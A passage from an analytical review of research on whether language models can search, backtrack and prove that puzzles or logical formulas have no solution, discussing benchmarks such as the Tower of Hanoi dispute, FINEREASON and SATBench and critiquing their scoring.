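|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expander (UNSAT) | 113 | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Ladder (UNSAT) | 33 | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Random (UNSAT) | 11 | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Random (SAT) | 2.5 | 92 | 100 | 38 |

Formulas that were harder for the solver weren't harder for every model. Llama 3.3 and Mistral did better on ladders, though the Mistral result could be chance, and Llama 4 did better on expanders. Averaged over the three models, the difference between ladders and expanders was only 1.7 points. The random UNSAT formulas were the easiest of the unsatisfiable ones for the solver, yet Llama 4 got none of them right and Mistral got only one.

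Most of the UNSAT scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing, partly because models tend to answer SAT. Differences between families may therefore reflect which formulas look satisfiable rather than how well models reason about them.

A second experiment showed how much a formula's appearance can affect accuracy. Verma took five UNSAT formulas, each stating that every pigeon has its own hole though there is one more pigeon than there are holes. For each, Verma made 15 new versions by renaming the variables and shuffling the order of the clauses and their parts. These changes affect neither the logic nor the length of the shortest proof. Llama 3.3 was right on all five originals but on only 6.7% of the new versions. It may have recognised the standard way of writing a famous problem. Llama 4 showed no such advantage on the originals, getting all five wrong and 6.7% of the new versions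 right.

Models also didn't write more when the solver had to search more. Llama 3.3 wrote a median of 555 tokens on expanders and 557 on ladders. Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model that Verma included only in this part, wrote 8,385 on expanders and 9,998 on ladders, with a limit of 16,384. With twice the limit and larger formulas, it wrote somewhat more on expanders, but the difference could be due to chance. It reached the 16,384-token limit on all 28 random UNSAT formulas for which it gave a verdict, although these were easy for the solver.

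These results leave open whether search affects model errors. The formulas in the accuracy test had only 12 to 30 variables. At up to 24 variables, the solver met about 3.5 times as many conflicts on expanders as on ladders, so the models never faced the 51-fold difference. Verma scored only the verdict, so some correct answers may be guesses. The test also included no leading reasoning model. A model that writes 555 tokens has little room to search, so there is no strong reason to expect its errors to depend on how much search a formula requires. In the study by Hazra and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, which does search, did worse in the region where solvers work hardest. Verma's results do show that a solver's effort can't be taken as a measure of difficulty for a model without testing that model.

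### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Even on a puzzle that requires search, a model can fail for unrelated reasons. The best-known argument over this began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. The other two involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

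Conventional models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Around that point, reasoning models also began to write shorter traces, even though they had not reached their token limit.

Shojaee and colleagues also checked the candidate solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote in its traces. On medium puzzles, it usually tried wrong solutions before it reached the right one. On the largest puzzles, it found no right solution and often stuck to an early wrong one. The researchers concluded that reasoning models have a limited ability to correct themselves and may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

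The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of self-correction because a fixed rule gives every move, so the solver never has to guess. When Shojaee and colleagues included a solution algorithm in the prompt, models still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a long procedure, whether or not they could have found it themselves.

The first widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), blamed output limits. The paper credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said it was meant as a joke, and it contained many mistakes. Some of its points were still correct.

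A solution for n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move. The table also shows the probability of completing a solution without errors, assuming each move has a 0.99 probability of being correct and errors are independent.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
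| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | below 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | below 0.01% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | below 0.01% |

The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, so Lawsen was right that the largest puzzles were impossible to answer in full. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those with more than 12 disks. But accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, where a full answer needs only a small part of the token limit. Models typically made their first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle at about move 40 of 255. Lawsen overestimated the tokens required in the first version, and acknowledged in the corrected version that the collapse comes well before the limit.

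Models may also have chosen to stop early. In a partial reproduction described in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that puzzles with nine or more disks would take too many tokens. It gave the correct algorithm, then listed incorrect moves without working them out. A choice to stop explains the shorter traces on large puzzles better than a failure of reasoning does, but it doesn't explain the errors at eight disks.

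*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of answer length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each new request starting from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks, so long answers weren't the only cause.

Small errors that add up could produce much of the collapse. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate per move makes accuracy drop steeply, as the last column of the table shows. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) favours this explanation. In its version of the puzzle, the disks had random labels, so a memorised solution would not help, and the prompt gave a rule for every move. Accuracy still fell as the number of requested moves grew.

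A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, though. If models got one move in 40 wrong, they would solve a five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always did. The error rate per move must therefore rise with the number of disks.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but models can clearly produce the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data and that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. Both points are reasonable, but neither writing the program nor carrying out the steps involves withdrawing a conclusion.

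### Impossible river crossings

The critics were right about River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues had marked every model wrong for failing to solve puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, but those puzzles have no solution. The revised paper covers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues point out that most models were already failing at three pairs, which takes 11 moves. That result still holds for the models they tested, and it is more relevant to revision than the Hanoi result because the solver has to choose among several possible crossings.

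Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later model, didn't have the same difficulty when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested it only on solvable puzzles. It had little trouble with two or three pairs and reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, and four pairs with that boat also took a lot of tokens.

The 100-pair puzzle is long but requires no search. Two pairs can cross and one can return, repeatedly, so that everyone stays with their own agent throughout the 197 crossings. With five pairs and a boat for three, two pairs can't cross together, and few sequences of crossings work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much search a puzzle needs. Gemini's results are consistent with difficulty in searching, but Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran each puzzle only ten times and don't report how often the model revised a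 choice.

### Later models on long puzzles

The drop at large sizes has persisted in newer models. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoids unsolvable puzzles by using only the Tower of Hanoi, and finds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 can solve it with up to roughly seven or eight disks. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, such as Sudoku, graph colouring and logical formulas. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%, at a size that depended on the puzzle. Much stronger models have come out since, so these sizes don't indicate current limits.

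Utsho and colleagues treat an abrupt drop as a sign that a model relies on heuristics, because they think genuine reasoning should decline gradually. But they also estimate the chance of success as p^L, where p is the chance that a step is right and L is the number of steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, where L doubles with each added disk, that formula also predicts an abrupt drop. Their published code for checking the checker-swapping puzzle also accepts a jump over any piece, although the rules allow a jump only over a piece of the other colour. Unlike the impossible river crossings, this error can only make scores too high.

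Access to code changes the results more than any other factor in these studies. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tests models on predicting the next step in problems of increasing depth. Without tools, two leading models each got 3 of 100 right at a depth of 127, and at 255 one got a single problem right and the other none. Every request at these depths finished, so technical failures weren't the cause. With tools, accuracy at large depth was 88%. The models could write a program, run it and revise it after seeing the output. This is a form of revision, but it is revision of code in response to outside feedback, and the program carries out the long chain of steps in which the model could have made a false deduction.

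## Recognising a dead end and stepping back

*FINEREASON* (Chen et al., February 2025; a different group from LR2Bench's Chen et al.) tests separately whether a model can notice a dead end and whether it can step back from one, abilities that exact match combines in a single score. The model sees a half-finished puzzle and must say either whether it still has a solution or what the next move should be.

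### Checking a state and choosing a move

The benchmark covers Sudoku, graph colouring, logic grid puzzles and the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. For each puzzle, a program builds a search tree. Each point in the tree is a state, which is the puzzle as filled in so far, and each branch makes the smallest possible change, such as adding one digit to a Sudoku. The program searches until no valid states remain to explore. This shows which states can still lead to a solution and which are dead ends. The researchers sampled 500 states for each kind of puzzle.

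In state checking, the model must say whether a state is solvable. In state transition, it sees the current state and some earlier ones, each correctly labelled as solvable or not, and must make exactly one move. From a solvable state, it should move forward to another solvable state. From a dead end, it should return to the parent, the state before the latest move.

One of the published Sudoku examples has its first seven rows complete. The table shows the last two rows and the digits each column still lacks.

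| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 8 | 3 | 6 | – | – | 5 | – | – | 7 | 2 |
| Row 9 | – | – | – | – | – | 4 | 3 | 8 | – |
| Digits lacking | 9 | 5 | 1, 4 | 7, 8 | 2 | 1 | 9 | none | 6 |

Column 3 is missing a 1 and a 4. Row 9 already has a 4, so the 4 goes in row 8 and the 1 in row 9. Similar deductions fill the other eight cells, so the state is solvable and writing the 4 in row 8 is a correct next move.

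The prompt also shows that the program has already tried placing a 1 in row 8, column 3, and that this move failed. The 1 breaks no rule immediately, but column 6 still needs a 1, and its only empty cell is also in row 8. This state is therefore a dead end, which a model can recognise only by looking ahead. In the transition task, a model given this state would have to erase the 1 and stop. Replacing the 1 with the correct 4 would count as an error because it combines two moves.

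### Scores from early 2025

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the six models that Chen and colleagues tested. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking is a reasoning model, like o1.

| Puzzle | GPT-4o, checking | GPT-4o, moves | Gemini Thinking, checking | Gemini Thinking, moves | o1, checking | o1, moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 52.4 | 38.8 | 69.2 | 48.8 | 81.0 | 70.2 |
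| Graph colouring | 56.4 | 49.4 | 92.6 | 46.4 | 94.6 | 65.0 |
| Game of 24 | 82.6 | 23.0 | 96.0 | 48.6 | 97.4 | 86.6 |
| Logic grid | 52.4 | 10.0 | 89.0 | 51.4 | 88.8 | 77.6 |

Half of the Sudoku states were dead ends, so random guessing would score about 50% on checking whether a state was solvable. GPT-4o barely beat that because it answered "solvable" for all but 20 of the 500 states. It caught only 16 of the 250 dead ends, or 6.4%. OpenAI's o1 caught 73.2% and wrongly rejected about 28 of the 250 solvable states. Gemini Thinking caught 87.2% but rejected nearly half of the solvable states.

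GPT-4o was less likely to miss dead ends in the Game of 24 than in Sudoku. In the Game of 24, it caught 95.6% of them but wrongly rejected about 30% of the solvable states. The researchers suggest the difference comes from search depth. A Game of 24 ends after three operations, while a Sudoku can have dozens of cells left to fill, and they think models assume a solution exists when they can't search far enough to check. Sudoku checks were more often wrong when more cells were empty, which fits this explanation.

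They also read o1's checking errors and found that the most common was misusing the information given. In one logic grid, o1 assigned the $125 price to Joey's cake even though a clue stated that Joey's cake and the $125 cake were different. A model that searches carefully can therefore still misjudge a dead end because it has misread a clue.

### Noticing and acting

In the transition task, the prompt says whether the current state is a dead end, so a wrong move can't result from overlooking one. Most models still moved forward from solvable Sudoku states more reliably than they moved back from dead ends. GPT-3.5 was an exception because it mostly guessed. The most common error overall was failing to return to the parent state. Models sometimes went back too far or to a state that wasn't on the path. Among the reasoning models, the next most common error was the double move described above,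 which replaces a bad digit instead of only erasing it.

These failures are surprising because a model at a dead end only has to copy the parent state, which the prompt includes under the label "one move ago". Recognising a dead end is clearly not enough to make a model step back as expected. But this is weak evidence that models can't backtrack, because the published prompt has no instruction to return to the parent. It calls for one move, "ensuring progress toward a valid solution", and erasing a digit may not look like progress.

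Chen and colleagues also report that most models are better at checking states than at choosing moves, which they call an "execution gap". The two scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing earns about 50% on checking and almost nothing on moves. A model that could judge 4.8% of the Sudoku states and guessed on the rest would match GPT-4o's 52.4%. The same calculation gives 62% for o1. Both corrected figures are lower than the models' scores for moves, so the gap reverses on Sudoku. It remains on the Game of 24, where GPT-4o's corrected checking score is 65%, compared with 23% for moves.

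The state tests also don't predict very well which model solves more puzzles. On the Game of 24, o1 beat the conventional model Gemini 2.0 Flash on both state tests but solved only 54.1% of the puzzles, while Gemini solved 83.7%. The researchers cite such reversals as a reason to distrust whole-puzzle scores, but the reversals could equally mean that the state tests leave out something a solver needs. On Sudoku, the state tests are clearly more informative, since GPT-4o and Gemini Thinking differed by 17 points on checking although neither solved any of the 51 puzzles.

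### Problems with the scoring

Going back exactly one level is often a poor search strategy. In the four-variable problem from the first section, suppose a model is at the dead end X=1, Y=1, Z=2. The expected move removes Z and leaves X=1, Y=1, which is also a dead end. Backjumping to X, the cause of the dead end, would count as an error. The prompt gives the verdicts on earlier states, so it may already show that X=1, Y=1 is a dead end.

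The Sudoku network built by Davis and colleagues did worst with a similar rule, returning to the point just before its latest guess. About 17% of the digits it ruled out under this rule were correct, compared with under 2% when it restarted from the original puzzle. The figure is high partly because the search spent more of its time with earlier wrong guesses still in place.

The logic grid scores have a different problem. The researchers could find only 94 suitable solvable states, so the other 406 of the 500 are dead ends. The paper doesn't explicitly state that state checking used this split, but the numbers fit only if it did. GPT-4o identified 47.8% of the dead ends, which is 194 of 406, and 88.2% of its "unsolvable" verdicts were right, which implies that it wrongly labelled 26 solvable states as unsolvable. It was therefore right about 194 dead ends and 68 solvable states, or 262 of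 500, which matches its reported accuracy of 52.4%.

A program that always answered "unsolvable" would score 81.2% on these states. The table shows results for solvable and unsolvable states separately, calculated the same way for each model.

| Logic grid checking | Overall accuracy | Dead ends recognised | Solvable states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsolvable" | 81.2% | 100% | 0% |
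| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 89.0% | 91.6% | 78% |
| o1 | 88.8% | 93.8% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 47.8% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.4% | 24.4% | 94% |

The reasoning models' scores of nearly 90% are less than eight points above what they would get by calling every state a dead end. They still recognised most of the solvable states as well as most of the dead ends, which a constant answer can't do. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores below 50% only because it tends to judge states solvable and most of them are dead ends.

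The imbalance makes the logic grid moves more informative, if they came from the same 500 states. With a score of 77.6%, o1 must have stepped back correctly from at least 294 of the 406 dead ends (72%), even if it made every forward move correctly. GPT-4o scored 10.0%, so it stepped back correctly from at most 50 (12%). o1 was therefore much better at stepping back than GPT-4o, at least under these rules.

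Neither task tests whether a model withdraws a false deduction. A program filled in the states by trial and error, so every value that needs removing is a failed guess, and in the transition task it is always the latest guess. The question also asks the model to check, so the model doesn't have to notice a problem unprompted. Tests that insert an error into a model's own reasoning come closer to requiring that.

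### Training on puzzle states

Chen and colleagues also tested whether practice on these tasks makes models better at mathematics. They used reinforcement learning to train two small reasoning models on 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 state-checking and transition tasks, and compared them with the same models trained on 2,000 mathematics problems. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

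| Model and training | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, no further training | 65.5 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 billion, mathematics only | 73.6 | 51.1 |
| 1.5 billion, mathematics and puzzles | 76.1 | 53.1 |
| 7 billion parameters, no further training | 79.7 | 63.2 |
| 7 billion, mathematics only | 82.3 | 70.7 |
| 7 billion, mathematics and puzzles | 87.4 | 71.4 |

Replacing half the mathematics with puzzles helped in all four comparisons, though the 7-billion-parameter model gained only 0.7 points on MATH. In larger runs with the smaller model, a mix of 80% mathematics and 20% puzzles worked best.

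It is unclear whether better revision caused these gains. The researchers don't report how well the trained models check states or choose moves, or whether they backtrack more often when solving mathematics problems. They also limited answers to 1,024 tokens in both training and testing, so a model that learned to finish sooner could score higher without revising anything. Training on a puzzle without dead ends would have been a useful comparison, because any short task with checkable answers might have had the same effect.

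### Exploring the same path again

A model can step back correctly and then try the same thing again. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LONGREASONARENA* by having models carry out algorithms step by step in text. They took programming problems from the practice site LeetCode and asked for the output for a particular input instead of a program. The hardest of the three levels requires roughly a million tokens of reasoning if a model takes no shortcuts.

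GPT-5 scored 84.2% on the easiest level and 27.8% on the hardest, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 66.1% and 17.6%. Ding and colleagues removed any problem for which either model solved all five hard examples, which lowers these scores. The scores also cover many algorithms that don't involve backtracking.

To test backtracking more closely, they gave QwQ a word search. The model had to trace a word through neighbouring cells of a letter grid without using a cell twice. When a path got stuck, the model had to return to an earlier letter and try another neighbour. As the researchers made the word longer on a grid of the same size, accuracy fell roughly linearly, and QwQ solved few puzzles with 20-letter words.

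In the published trace, QwQ follows a path until the next letter isn't available, writes that it will take a different route, and then goes back through cells it has already tried. It found only 4.9 distinct paths per puzzle on average, counting stretches of at least three cells that matched the start of the word. Ding and colleagues call this insufficient exploration, but they don't report how many such paths the grids contained, so the repetition in the trace is more convincing evidence.

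QwQ may repeat paths because it loses track of what it has already written. In another task, which requires no backtracking, it had to find two numbers in a list that add up to a given sum. About 98% of its arithmetic was correct, but it often failed to recognise that the number it needed had already appeared. With lists of 1,000 numbers, it never succeeded. A classical solver avoids repeating failed paths by recording the combinations it has ruled out, called nogoods.

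GPT-5 also labelled QwQ's wrong answers across the whole benchmark and found backtracking failures in 89.2% of them. This figure is limited evidence because the definition included not exploring alternatives adequately, which could describe almost any failed search. A comparison on the easiest problems is more useful. Failed traces moved back and forth between wrong results 1.03 times on average, compared with 0.2 times for successful ones. However, failed traces were also much longer, so they had more opportunities to do this.

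### Following a model's own states

*FINEREASON* tests models on states that a program has chosen. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks the states a model reaches in its own reasoning. A language model translates each step of that reasoning into an operation, such as adding a result, making a guess or rejecting one. A program then rebuilds the search tree and checks whether each state can still lead to a solution. The main results are for Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, which attempted each ZebraLogic puzzle three times.

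Qwen3-8B solved the puzzle in 70.2% of these attempts and ran out of tokens in 27.0%, so it rarely finished with a wrong grid. The unfinished attempts spent 58% of their tokens in dead ends, compared with 25% for the finished ones. Puzzle difficulty doesn't fully explain this difference, because on puzzles where the model finished some attempts but not others, it typically spent about 5,100 tokens in dead ends when it ran out and 2,600 when it finished.

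Much of this waste came from not recognising dead ends. Across ZebraLogic, the Game of 24 and a set of planning problems, returns to a dead part of the tree accounted for only about a sixth of the tokens Qwen3-8B spent in dead ends. In most of these returns, the model had never rejected that part. Returning to dead ends was therefore a smaller problem for Qwen3-8B than staying in them too long, although these tasks differ from QwQ's word search.

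The model didn't always abandon a guess after recognising it as a dead end. In 48% of the ZebraLogic attempts, it derived something from a guess that it had already rejected. The rejection had been correct in 91% of these cases, and the model usually resumed the guess without saying so. Larger models did this less often, and conclusions drawn from rejected guesses rarely reached the final answer. Rejecting a good guess was harder to undo. On ZebraLogic, Qwen3-8B returned to only 21% of the good guesses it had rejected, compared with 43% of those it had dropped without rejecting.

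False deductions were the hardest to notice. On ZebraLogic, the model never checked 59% of the deductions that its earlier results ruled out. It checked and approved another 36%, and its first check caught only 5%. This measures noticing more directly than *FINEREASON* does, because nobody asked the model to check.

The results depend on how accurately the language model translates each step. Its translations matched the reference labels at least 89% of the time under a lenient comparison. Four human experts confirmed 78% of the flagged unsupported deductions they were shown, but only 32% of the cases flagged as a model dropping a promising approach. The figures for dropped approaches are therefore less reliable than those for unsupported deductions.

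### Newer models and an undo button

If models struggled only because they can't easily erase text, letting them undo moves should help. Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this with eight openly available models in *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* The models drew a path through a grid one step at a time, and the finished path had to satisfy rules such as keeping stones of different colours apart. In one version, the models could undo moves.

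Undoing moves helped every model reach the end of the grid more often. For GPT-OSS 120B, the strongest model, the share of finished paths rose from 85% to 94%. But its share of correct solutions fell from 16.0% to about 10%, while several weaker models gained one to three percentage points. The stronger models rarely undid moves.

Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that training discourages models from correcting themselves, but they don't test this. Another possible explanation is that the models used the undo option mainly for dead ends they could see. A path with no legal move left is obviously stuck, and undoing moves fixes that. It is harder to notice when a path has made one of the other rules impossible to satisfy, because the path may still look fine. Once it reaches the exit, the attempt ends and no moves can be undone.

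Other 2026 benchmarks include dead ends but test different abilities. In *Lost in the Grid* (2026), models play Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets, and a solver checks after every push whether the level can still be solved. The interactive version ends the game at the first dead end, so it tests whether models avoid dead ends but not whether they can recover from them. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a system of moving tokens can ever reach a state with no available move. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort scored 96.4% on the easy problems and 77.8% on the hard ones, but these averages include several other tasks.

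A newer model has shown the same optimism that GPT-4o showed on Sudoku. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.4 without reasoning claimed that 25 of 28 unsolvable mazes had a route to the exit. With a medium amount of reasoning, it made this mistake on only six. The models had to read the mazes from images, so some of the remaining errors may come from misreading where the walls are.

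## Proving that no solution exists

GPT-5.4 claimed routes through mazes that had none, and models often make a similar mistake by calling unsatisfiable logical formulas satisfiable. One reason is that proving a formula unsatisfiable (UNSAT) takes more work than proving it satisfiable (SAT). One satisfying assignment proves SAT, but to prove UNSAT a solver has to divide the possibilities into cases and find a conflict in every one.

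### Splitting into cases

This formula has two variables and four clauses:

- A or B
- A or not B
- not A or B
- not A or not B

Suppose A is true. The third clause then requires B to be true and the fourth requires it to be false, which is a conflict. The solver withdraws its assumption and sets A to false. Now the first clause requires B to be true and the second requires it to be false. Both values of A lead to a conflict, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

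A model that only proposes and checks complete candidates has four to try.

| A | B | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | not A or not B |
| true | false | not A or B |
| false | true | A or not B |
| false | false | A or B |

Each candidate satisfies three of the four clauses, so a model that overlooks the failed clause can mistake the candidate for a solution. If the model had a 10% chance of overlooking the failed clause in each check, it would have a 34% chance of wrongly accepting at least one of the four candidates. With 20 variables, there are over a million candidates. A model can try only a few of them, and their failure doesn't rule out the rest.

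Unsatisfiable formulas are useful for studying revision because a complete proof requires rejecting every assumption made along the way. But a correct verdict doesn't show that the proof was sound. A model can reject every case because of conflicts produced by its own false deductions, and still correctly conclude that no solution exists.

### How failing traces differed

*The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) compared successful and failed reasoning on satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas in five open models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and OLMo2-13B. A conventional solver supplied the correct verdicts. On a satisfiable formula, the model also had to give an assignment that satisfied every clause, but on an unsatisfiable one only its verdict counted.

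The researchers wanted both successes and failures from each model, so they concentrated on difficulty levels where its accuracy was between 30% and 90%. Qwen3-14B scored above 90% at every level and mainly supplied correct traces. A program then labelled each sentence in the traces by matching patterns. The labels included planning, assigning values, verifying clauses, backtracking and giving the final answer.

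The table compares Llama3-8B's wrong traces on satisfiable formulas with correct traces from three models. Both sides of each comparison use the same formulas and prompts. The cycle rate measures how often a trace returns to a recent pattern of sentence types, and the entropy measures how varied the transitions between types are. The wrong trace comes first in each pair.

| Measure | Against Qwen3-14B | Against Llama3-70B | Against Llama3-8B itself |
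|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 3,294 / 7,936 | 3,555 / 2,284 | 3,449 / 3,208 |
| Verifying sentences | 61% / 49% | 61% / 64% | 60% / 63% |
| Backtracking sentences | 4% / 2% | 4% / 1% | 4% / 2% |
| Cycle rate | 0.56 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.56 |
| Entropy | 0.58 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.59 / 0.61 |

Qwen3-14B's wrong traces were shorter and more repetitive than its correct ones. The final answer began 77% of the way through the wrong traces, compared with 90% for the correct ones. The wrong traces mentioned about as many of the clauses, so the model hadn't simply ignored more of the formula. Sourav and Balwani call this pattern "premature verification collapse".

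Most of the difference between correct and wrong traces disappears when both come from the same family of models. The researchers consider repetition and low variety the robust signs of failure, but within the Llama family the differences are only about 0.01 and 0.03. When they compared correct and wrong traces from the same model, for Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and OLMo2-13B, the wrong traces were slightly less repetitive. The large differences therefore probably reflect how Qwen and Llama write. Qwen3-14B's correct traces also average exactly 60.00 sentences in two comparisons, which suggests that the researchers cut long traces off at 60.

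Backtracking is the exception, since all three models backtracked more in their wrong traces than in their correct ones, from nearly twice as often for Llama3-8B to more than three times as often for OLMo2-13B. A high count of backtracking sentences is therefore no sign of success. This doesn't show that backtracking caused the failures, because a model that runs into more conflicts has more to take back.

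### A prompt that asks for contradictions

When the Llama and OLMo models failed on unsatisfiable formulas, they usually claimed a solution, while the Qwen models got nearly all of these formulas right. At the levels chosen for it, Llama3-70B was right on 52.6% of satisfiable formulas but only 15.9% of unsatisfiable ones, where it claimed a solution in 80% of its attempts. In its wrong traces, it checked candidates more and searched for contradictions less than in its correct ones.

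Sourav and Balwani conclude that the models were using the wrong procedure, looking for an assignment when they needed a proof. They tested whether the types of sentence in a trace could separate wrong claims of SAT from correct verdicts of UNSAT, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the features tied directly to the answer, the scores for the three models were between 0.80 and 0.91. With only the sentences before the answer, they were between 0.51 and 0.57. Wrong and right traces therefore looked much the same until the model gave its answer, which is weak support for the idea that the wrong traces followed a different procedure from the start.

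The researchers then had Llama3-70B redo formulas on which it had wrongly claimed a solution, using one of two prompts. The plain retry told the model that its previous answer might be incorrect and asked it to try again carefully. The proof-search prompt asked it to split the problem into cases, work out what each case forces, and look for clauses that could no longer be satisfied. Accuracy was 13.3% originally, 10.0% after the plain retry and 85.0% after the proof-search prompt. The proof-search prompt corrected 44 of 52 false claims, compared with six for the plain retry.

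These percentages fit a set of 60 unsatisfiable formulas, eight of which the model originally got right. If so, the model lost all eight correct answers on the plain retry and kept seven with the proof-search prompt.

Llama3-70B may have been able to prove unsatisfiability all along and only needed an instruction to try, since smaller Qwen models solved similar formulas without special instructions. But the proof-search prompt also favoured the answer UNSAT. It included a statement that the formula might be UNSAT and an instruction to try to prove this. It also required a complete, verified assignment before any claim of SAT, while nobody checked the proofs of UNSAT.

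Every formula in the rerun was unsatisfiable, so a model that answered "UNSAT" without reasoning would have scored 100%. Sourav and Balwani report no test of the prompt on satisfiable formulas. If the prompt made the model answer "UNSAT" 85% of the time regardless of the formula, the model would get the same 85.0% score in the rerun but at most 15% on satisfiable formulas.

The plain retry shows that casting doubt on the earlier answer wasn't enough to make the model switch to UNSAT. It doesn't separate the effect of the instructions on method from the effect of the hint about the answer, though a third prompt with only the hint would help to do so. The share of sentences searching for contradictions rose from 6.6% to 11.0%, but the prompt had asked for such sentences, so they might have appeared even if the reasoning was unsound.

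The result shows that Llama3-70B's verdicts depend heavily on the prompt, but Sourav and Balwani say it doesn't show that the model knew the correct answer internally. They also acknowledge that they needed the solver's verdicts to choose which answers to rerun, and that the proof-search prompt was longer and more detailed than the plain retry.

A model's verdict that a formula is unsatisfiable can depend on the formula's appearance. Verma built 48 satisfiable formulas that resemble the unsatisfiable pigeonhole problem. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly called 18.8% of them unsatisfiable, compared with 2.1% of random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. Llama 4 Maverick showed almost no such difference.

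### Matched pairs of formulas

A fairer test would give the model satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas that look alike. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, made such pairs by taking an unsatisfiable formula and either negating one part of a clause, replacing one variable or deleting a clause. They used a solver to confirm that the changed formula was satisfiable. For example, deleting "A or B" from the four-clause formula above would leave a solution in which both variables are false.

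The test used 70 pairs of formulas for each number of variables, with one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula in each pair. A pair counted as correct only if the model got both formulas right. If r_S is the share of satisfiable formulas the model gets right and r_U the share of unsatisfiable ones, the share of correct pairs lies between max(0, r_S + r_U − 1) and min(r_S, r_U). A model that always answers "SAT" gets half the formulas right but no pairs, while one that guesses at random gets, on average, half the formulas and a quarter of the pairs.

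On 3-SAT formulas with 25 or more variables, conventional models typically got fewer than 20% of pairs right, which is worse than flipping a coin, because they tended to call both formulas satisfiable. GPT-5 got 79% right at 25 variables and 35% at 50. But only about 20% of its runs at 50 variables finished before timing out, so the 35% doesn't show what it could do with more time.

GPT-5 did much better on 2-SAT, where each clause has two parts and a fast method can always determine whether a solution exists. It remained highly accurate up to 50 variables, while Claude Opus 4 failed on almost all pairs with more than ten variables. GPT-5 did worse when Zhang and colleagues translated the 3-SAT pairs into questions about whether a limited number of points in a network could touch every line. At 25 variables, it got 79% of pairs right in the original form and about 27% after translation.

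A model will usually score lower on pairs of formulas than on single formulas, even without any bias, because it has to get both answers in a pair right. On a set of graph colouring problems, GPT-5 got 77% of single problems right and 60% of pairs. Two independent answers, each right 77% of the time, would both be right 59% of the time, so independent errors would be enough to explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues instead take the gap as evidence that ordinary accuracy overstates reasoning ability.

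Their prompt also asked each model to report how many times it had branched and backtracked. On random formulas with 75 variables, a conventional solver branched most in the hard region described earlier, but the branch counts the models reported did not peak there. A model's own count of its backtracks is therefore poor evidence of how much it searched.

Pairs like these would be a good test of the proof-search prompt. If the prompt only made Llama3-70B answer UNSAT more often, the model would gain about as many correct answers on unsatisfiable formulas as it lost on satisfiable ones, and its score on pairs would hardly improve.

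### Contradictions in story form

*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns logical formulas into 2,100 word puzzles, each with a story and a list of conditions. The model must say whether the conditions can all hold. The prompt lists both possible answers, and the model must also give either an assignment that meets the conditions or an explanation of the contradiction. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on the hardest puzzles, which have 31 to 50 conditions.

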